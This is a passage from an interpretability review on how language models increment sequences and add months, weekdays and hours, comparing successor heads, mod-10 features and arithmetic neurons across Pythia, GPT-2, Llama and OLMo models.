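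Haim and McNamee saw a similar division in Llama, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Editing the starting month or the number of months changed the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while editing the result at the last position changed it in roughly the last third. The switch was sharp in all three models and also appeared for weekdays and clock times. This suggests the timing is common, but their experiment could not show whether the models add in base ten.

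### The 28 neurons that add

Very few neurons produce most of the layer 18 MLP's contribution to the sum. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons for which a large part of the output lay within the directions that hold the result of a sum. They set the cut-off by eye and got 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP. When they repeated the search for months, weekdays and hours, they found subsets of the same 28, plus one extra neuron for hours.

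The next table shows the model's accuracy when either the 28 neurons or all the others in that MLP are set to zero. The first three rows cover steps of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept in that MLP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition, 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

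Removing 28 neurons did far more harm than removing the thousands of others in the layer, so the damage can't come just from disturbing the MLP. But the model doesn't rely on those 28 alone. Without them, it still got more than a third of the month questions right, and when they were the only neurons kept in layer 18, the MLPs in every other layer were still intact. The drop from 95% to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers, perhaps because the cut-off missed some neurons that track larger amounts.

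The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with the same period, so the model in effect solves several small sums at once. For 6 + 8, the period-2 group determines whether the answer is even, the period-5 group computes a remainder of 1 + 3 = 4, and the period-10 group computes a last digit of 4. These three results fit 4, 14 and 24 equally well, so the groups with longer periods have to distinguish them.

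Llama's MLPs are well suited to combining two numbers because each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

activation = SiLU(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*)

Here *h* is the vector that the MLP receives, *g* and *u* are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative values. Adding two angles requires products of their sines and cosines, which this multiplication can supply. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly the starting hour with one set of weights and mainly the number of hours with the other. In one period-5 neuron, the first reading is high for starting hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, and the second is high for steps of one, six or eleven hours.

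The model combines the outputs of several neurons to get the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the neurons in a group add up to a vector that points to 22's place on that group's circle. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two period-2 neurons, which separate even results from odd ones, the model shifted probability from the correct month to the months on either side.

### How this differs from incrementing

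The closest link between this mechanism and the successor head in Pythia-1.4B is that both rely on a number code that repeats every ten and extends beyond numerals. Edits using features learned mostly from numerals changed the successor head's answers for months, and edits using probes trained only on sums changed Llama's.

A successor head always adds one, so a fixed linear map is enough. In "six months after August", both the month and the number can vary, so the model has to multiply their codes, which requires an MLP. GPT-J divides addition between heads and MLPs in the same way. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* attributes about 84% of the attention layers' effect on GPT-J's sums to 20 of the 448 heads. The paper also finds signs of the same method in Pythia-6.9B, a larger relative of the model with the best-studied successor head, so one model family may contain both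 mechanisms.

Stepping from December to January is a problem for both successor heads and the mechanism in Llama. December is month 12, so it shares a mod-10 feature with February, month 2. A head that used only this feature would step from December to the third or thirteenth member of the sequence. To reach January, it has to use other information in the vector. In Llama, later layers have to turn 13 into "January".

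Heads may still contribute to larger steps. When Lan and colleagues removed three heads from Llama-2-7B, including its likely successor head, the model got more date problems wrong, although it still solved most of them. The heads may carry the month or the number to the place where an MLP adds them, which would explain the extra errors, but the experiment did not test this.

### The unusual numbering of weekdays

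The weekday results seem to conflict with the earlier work. Editing mod-10 features did not steer the successor head in Pythia-1.4B on weekdays, yet Llama appears to add weekdays in base ten. The clearest evidence for base-ten addition is that ablating the 28 neurons lowered weekday accuracy from 92% to 41%.

When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday results into sums, the answers were about four higher than expected, as if Monday were counted as 5 instead of 1. When they steered the model with the probes, the results were most consistent if Saturday was counted as 0. They had no good explanation for these numbers and called this part of the work messy.

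The two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the next Monday is 12. The weekday edits changed only the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, on which numbers that differ by 10 are the same point, so these three days could also be numbered 0, 1 and 2. This is an inference from the published numbers, but including the longer periods in the edits would be an easy way to test it.

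An unusual numbering could also explain part of the failure in Pythia-1.4B. If that model, like Llama, doesn't count Monday as 1, the edits removed and added the wrong features. But edits to letters also failed, and Llama's numbering of weekdays is no reason to expect that failure.

Where the two experiments measured the code may matter more. The successor-head edits changed a token's vector just after the first MLP, whereas in Llama, 18 layers come before the one that does the addition. Weekdays match numbers only loosely in Llama's embeddings, so the model may convert a day into a number within those 18 layers. Both results can be correct, since the models, layers and tasks all differ.

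### Other models and other questions

Nobody has yet repeated Feucht and colleagues' month and weekday experiments on a second model. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) report related evidence for plain sums in *Modular Arithmetic*. In four models, including Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, they identified separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. When they replaced the units group's activity during 347 + 231 with its activity during 261 + 512 = 773, the answer changed from 578 to 573.

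Such swaps of the units digit produced exactly the intended number 51% of the time in Llama 3 8B, 44% in OLMo 2 7B and 24% in Llama 3 70B. These groups are much larger than the set of 28 neurons, since on average about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them. The experiment supports the idea that several models add digit by digit, but not that a small module handles both addition and months.

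Feucht and colleagues tested only forward steps, and the same neurons may not handle backward steps, as in "What month is four months before July?" In Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 neurons most sensitive to each digit in addition with the corresponding 100 in subtraction. Only about 9% to 20% of the neurons appeared in both sets.

It is also unknown how the later layers turn 14 into February. They could subtract 12 or store a separate month for each number. The model's accuracy was 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. Separate associations would explain this decline fairly naturally, because the model has probably had less training on larger numbers, but subtraction that becomes less reliable as the numbers grow would also fit.

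The most important missing test for successor heads is one that isolates a single step. The month questions included steps of one month, but the ablation results combine these with longer steps, and none of the prompts was a plain list such as "January, February, March". Llama might continue the list by adding 3 and 1 in layer 18, or a successor head might produce "April" directly. Researchers could remove the 28 neurons and a successor head separately and compare the effects on the list and on "one month after March". If the list depended mainly on the head and the question mainly on the neurons, the model would have two ways to get from March to April.

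## How far successor heads recur across models and during training

Most of the detailed experiments on successor heads used Pythia-1.4B or GPT-2 Small. Gould and colleagues also ran a broader but shallower survey, recording the highest successor score in each model. They found successor heads in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

| Test | Models |
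|---|---|
| Highest successor score in the model | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models of many sizes |
| Successor score for each family of tokens | Pythia-1.4B, GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B |
| Successor score on Roman numerals | OpenAI's GPT-2 models, Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters, the original Llama-7B |
| Mod-10 features | Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B, a retrained GPT-2 Medium |
| Successor score during training | several Pythia models, a GPT-2 Medium trained at Stanford |
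| Effect on ordinary text | Pythia-1.4B |

### Exceptions and uneven tests

GPT-2 Large has no successor head. Gould and colleagues describe it as "a randomly selected model without a successor head", which implies that at least one other model also lacked one. Size does not explain the absence, because both the smaller GPT-2 Small and the larger GPT-2 XL have one. Perhaps two or three heads in GPT-2 Large each handle some of the sequences, so that none increments more than half of the tokens, or its best head may fall just below that threshold. Successor heads therefore occur in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but not in every model in that range.

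Scores from different families also come from different tests. Gould and colleagues could test each model only on sequence members that are single tokens in its vocabulary. In GPT-2 and Pythia, numbers make up about two thirds of the succession dataset. Llama-2's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so "13" and "143" are not single tokens. If we count each member once and assume that all the words are single tokens, numbers make up only about a tenth of Llama-2's test. A high score in Pythia may therefore mostly reflect incrementing numbers, while a high score in Llama-2 has to come mostly from letters and words. This makes the Llama-2 result more impressive in one respect, but it also makes differences in score between the two families hard to interpret.

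Scores for separate token families help with this problem, but Gould and colleagues report them for only one model from each of the three model families.

### Roman numerals

The succession dataset leaves out Roman numerals, so they can be used to test whether the heads increment sequences other than those used to select them. The best heads in all the Pythia models that Gould and colleagues tested did well, as did many of the others. The original Llama-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2-7B, did poorly, but its result does not show that the Llama-2 heads would too.

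The Roman numeral test checks the researchers' selection of heads, not whether a model can increment a sequence it has never seen, since the models had presumably read many Roman numerals during training. A high score shows that a head chosen for incrementing numbers, days and letters also handles another sequence, which would be surprising if the selection had reflected a quirk of the dataset.

The result also helps explain why L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B did so badly on vectors that combined the index part of a Roman numeral with the type part of another sequence. Pythia-1.4B is among the models that did well on real Roman numerals. Given the index of "VI" and the type of "Monday", the head produced "VII", the correct successor of "VI", instead of "Sunday". The failure therefore reflects leakage in the projection more than an inability to increment Roman numerals.

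### How widely the mod-10 features recur

Two models can have heads that do the same job while representing numbers differently. To test for a shared representation, Gould and colleagues repeated the sparse-autoencoder experiment on Pythia-2.8B and on a retrained version of GPT-2 Medium, using the same autoencoder settings as for Pythia-1.4B. Numbers with the same last digit again tended to share a feature, and when that feature passed through the head, the output favoured numbers ending in the next digit.

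Fu and colleagues later found that nearly every language model's number embeddings have a component that repeats every ten, so shared features alone would be weak evidence about the heads. The outputs matter more because they show that the successor heads in these models can also turn such a feature into the next digit.

Gould and colleagues' plots support the claim that successor heads use similar mod-10 features in three models from two families, although they conclude that this holds "in all cases". They did not show the features in Llama-2, and they could not have run the same experiment there because it needs the numbers up to 500 to be single tokens. They edited the features only in Pythia-1.4B, so the replications in other models show what the head does with a feature on its own, but not whether swapping one feature for another changes the answer for a real token.

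### What weak universality means here

Gould and colleagues describe their findings as evidence for weak universality, a term they take from Bilal Chughtai and colleagues. They use it to mean that the same kind of component appears in models of different sizes and architectures, though its layer, head number and exact workings may differ. A stronger form would require every model to have a successor head and all these heads to read the same features.

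The survey supports the weak form fairly well. The three families differ in architecture as well as size. In Pythia, the attention heads and MLP in a given layer read the same vector, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP reads a vector to which the heads have already added their output. Successor heads appear in both, so they do not depend on this difference. GPT-2 Large counts against the stronger form, whose second requirement is mostly untested outside GPT-2 and Pythia because the evidence on mod-10 features is limited.

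However, there is less independent evidence than the number of models suggests. The Pythia models share an architecture, a training setup and training text, so anything in that text that encourages a successor head will do so at every size. Finding the head in another Pythia model therefore supports universality less than finding it in a new family would. All three families are also transformers trained mainly on English text, so the survey cannot show whether other kinds of network develop anything similar.

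### When the heads appear in training

Pythia's developers saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Gould and colleagues used them to track the highest successor score over time, and did the same for Stanford's version of GPT-2 Medium. The scores rose gradually, whereas induction heads tend to form within a short period early in training.

Gould and colleagues offered the rise as further evidence that successor heads help a model predict text. On its own, the rise is weak evidence, because many properties of a network change as it learns, including some that don't affect its predictions. The ablations on ordinary text test the claim much more directly.

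Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the timing more closely in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each of many checkpoints, they searched for the circuit that a model uses for the greater-than task, in which it must complete a sentence about a war with a later year. They then measured how strongly the heads in that circuit behaved as successor heads.

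In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, less than 1% of the 300 billion tokens used to train each model. Successor heads and the ability to do the greater-than task appeared at around the same time. Larger models did not develop the heads much earlier than smaller ones.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn a skill earlier the more often the training text requires it. If so, the Pythia models would all learn to increment at about the same point in training, whatever their size, because they were trained on the same text. This explanation is reasonable, but it also limits the finding, because a model trained on text with fewer lists and dates might develop the head later. A study of one model family cannot rule this out.

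The early appearance of the heads may be consistent with the gradual rise that Gould and colleagues saw, because a head could begin to increment early and then improve slowly as it learned more sequences. The checkpoints are too far apart to show how abruptly the heads first appear. One is at about 1.1 billion tokens and the next is at about 2.1 billion, so a change that took a few hundred million tokens could fall entirely between them.

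The two studies also measured succession differently. Tigges and colleagues rebuilt the successor score because the original code was not public. They used only numbers, number words, days and months, and they required the successor to have a higher logit than every other token in the dataset, not just those in its own family. Given "February", a head that ranked "three" above "March" would fail their test but could pass the original one. They also rescaled each model's results over training, so their curves show when the behaviour was strongest but not whether any head scored above one half.

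### How the role can move between heads

Tigges and colleagues found that successor behaviour later declined, even though the models remained good at the greater-than task. They suggest that fewer heads may have been incrementing, each with a larger effect on the output. This is possible because a successor score measures only the order of the logits, not their size.

The task allows another explanation, because any later year is a good answer. A head that stopped ranking the next number first but still favoured larger numbers would get a lower successor score without hurting performance on the task. Testing the same checkpoints on numbered lists, where only the exact successor is correct, would help distinguish the two explanations.

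The decline is also hard to interpret because the paper describes the measurement in one passage as a sum over all the heads in the circuit and in another as the score of the top head. A sum could fall because the weaker heads had stopped incrementing while the best head stayed the same, whereas a fall in the top score would mean that the model's main successor head had changed.

Tigges and colleagues tracked individual heads in Pythia-160M during training. L5H9 was the main successor head for most of training, but it lost this behaviour towards the end, just as L11H0 began to show more of it. Other roles also shifted. For example, L4H6 became a name-copying head after 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost that role after 30 billion.

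The move from L5H9 to L11H0 may have changed how the successor reaches the output. L11H0 is in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the heads and the MLP run in parallel, so no later head or MLP can process what it writes. L5H9, by contrast, could also affect the answer through the six later layers. If L11H0 writes the successor straight to the output, as L12H0 does in Pythia-1.4B, it could have a strong effect without help from other heads. Tigges and colleagues did not measure this.

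A name such as L5H9 therefore identifies a successor head only at a particular stage of training. Gould and colleagues plotted the highest score in a model, which can hide a change of this kind because different heads can have the highest score at different times. The change fits weak universality, since a different head came to perform the same function. But researchers who fine-tune a model, or train it for longer, should repeat the test before relying on an old label.

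It is less clear whether the underlying method stays the same when the head changes. Tigges and colleagues found that it did for indirect object identification, where the same types of head continued to contribute most at each stage, even as individual heads took on or lost these roles. They did not run this analysis for succession.

Other research suggests that a role sometimes stays with the same heads during training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads in a 14-million-parameter model kept copying throughout training, even when the researchers altered the training data, and suggests that circuits in smaller models are relatively rigid. Tigges and colleagues found nearly the opposite trend within Pythia, where circuits changed more in the 70-million and 160-million-parameter models than in the larger ones. The two studies examined different heads and used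 different measurements, so the change in Pythia-160M could be typical of successor heads or peculiar to one training run.

Repeating the training from different random starting points could help show whether GPT-2 Large lacks a successor head because of its architecture or by chance. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) did this for heads that attend to the previous token, which appeared at roughly the same stage in every run of Pythia-14M.

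### A search by attention pattern

The most recent study to compare succession across model families seems to challenge the idea that successor heads recur. Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on 118 sequences of five items, such as consecutive months, and asked each model for the next item. OLMo and OLMoE are newer open models trained on different text from Pythia. OLMoE is also a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 1 billion of its roughly 7 billion parameters for any one token.

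Xu chose five heads in each model by their attention to the last item, not by their output. The table compares the drop, in percentage points, from removing these heads with the drop from removing five random heads in the same layers.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 78.8% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| Drop without the five selected heads | 38.1 | 80.5 | 1.7 |
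| Average drop without five random heads | 21.0 | 57.5 | 21.3 |
| Standard deviation of the random drops | 29.5 | 18.1 | 31.7 |

The selected heads do not stand out clearly from random ones in any of the models. In Pythia, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by about 0.6 standard deviations more than the average for random heads, and removing one set of random heads lowered it by 73 points. In OLMo, the difference was about 1.3 standard deviations, but the drop could not have been larger because accuracy had already reached zero. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads did less harm than removing random ones usually did.

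The random results vary so much because many of the heads are in the first layers, where removing almost any group of heads can disrupt all later layers. All five selected heads in OLMo are in layer 0, as are two of the five in OLMoE. The usual weight-based test does not apply to these layer 0 heads, because they run before MLP0.

Xu concluded that it makes little sense to ask for "the" circuit behind an ability. For successor heads, that conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Xu cites Gould and colleagues for the idea that successor heads attend to the current token, but they define a successor head only by its output. A head that always attends to the current token may just copy it, and a real successor head may attend mostly to other tokens, as L9H1 in GPT-2 Small does on the weekday prompts.

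The heads that Xu selected in Pythia 1B also appear to have more general functions. Two of the five, L7H0 and L8H5, were also among the five heads selected for the greater-than task, and L7H0 is an induction head. The search for attention to the current token evidently found heads that move information in several kinds of prompt.

Researchers could easily compare the two methods on Pythia 1B. Gould and colleagues reported good Roman-numeral scores for all Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters, which should include this one. Researchers could find its successor head from the weights, check whether it is one of Xu's five, and remove it on the same 118 sequences. If the head was not among the five and accuracy fell sharply, the attention search had missed an important head. If accuracy hardly changed, the head would recur without being necessary, which would cast more doubt on its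 importance.

Removing eight heads that attend to the previous token did the most damage in OLMoE, a drop of 57.6 points. Xu proposes that many abilities in mixture-of-experts models depend on such heads, and suggests testing the idea on Mixtral and DBRX, two other models of this type. But the result does not rule out a successor head in OLMoE, because the previous-token heads might play a supporting role, like the heads that detect an ordered sequence in GPT-2 Small.

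Xu's study is therefore evidence against searching by attention pattern, but it doesn't show whether OLMo and OLMoE have heads that would pass the weight-based test. Researchers could run that test on both models, since their weights are public. It should work even for OLMoE, because its first MLP stage, though made up of 64 experts, still processes each token separately.

### One label for different kinds of head

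*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, the September 2026 study of counting, uses "successor-like" for heads that attend to the preceding separator. Its experiments used a small transformer trained to count characters by listing them one at a time, with a separator before each. Turning off the strongest successor-like head lowered the accuracy of the final count from 95% to 45%, while turning off three other heads in the same layer left it between 79% and 94%.

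The head matters for counting, but not necessarily because it increments anything. The study suggests that it may pass information used to find one character to the next step.

### Newer model families

No survey of successor scores in Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen seems to have appeared since the 2023 study. The evidence from other models is scattered, and the tests differ. Anthropic found heads that increment in one of its own 18-layer models. Lan and colleagues identified a likely successor head in Llama-2-7B, but they used a different score. Elhelo and Geva worked from the weights, as the 2023 study did, but they covered only years and used a much looser threshold.

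A new survey would have to adapt the test. For models that read numbers digit by digit, it would need to report days, months and letters separately, because otherwise a handful of digits would represent the whole number sequence. It might also need to leave out MLP0, as Elhelo and Geva did for Llama-3.1 70B. If no head in a newer model scored above one half, researchers would have to check whether the model lacked successor heads or the shortcut through MLP0 was no longer a good approximation.
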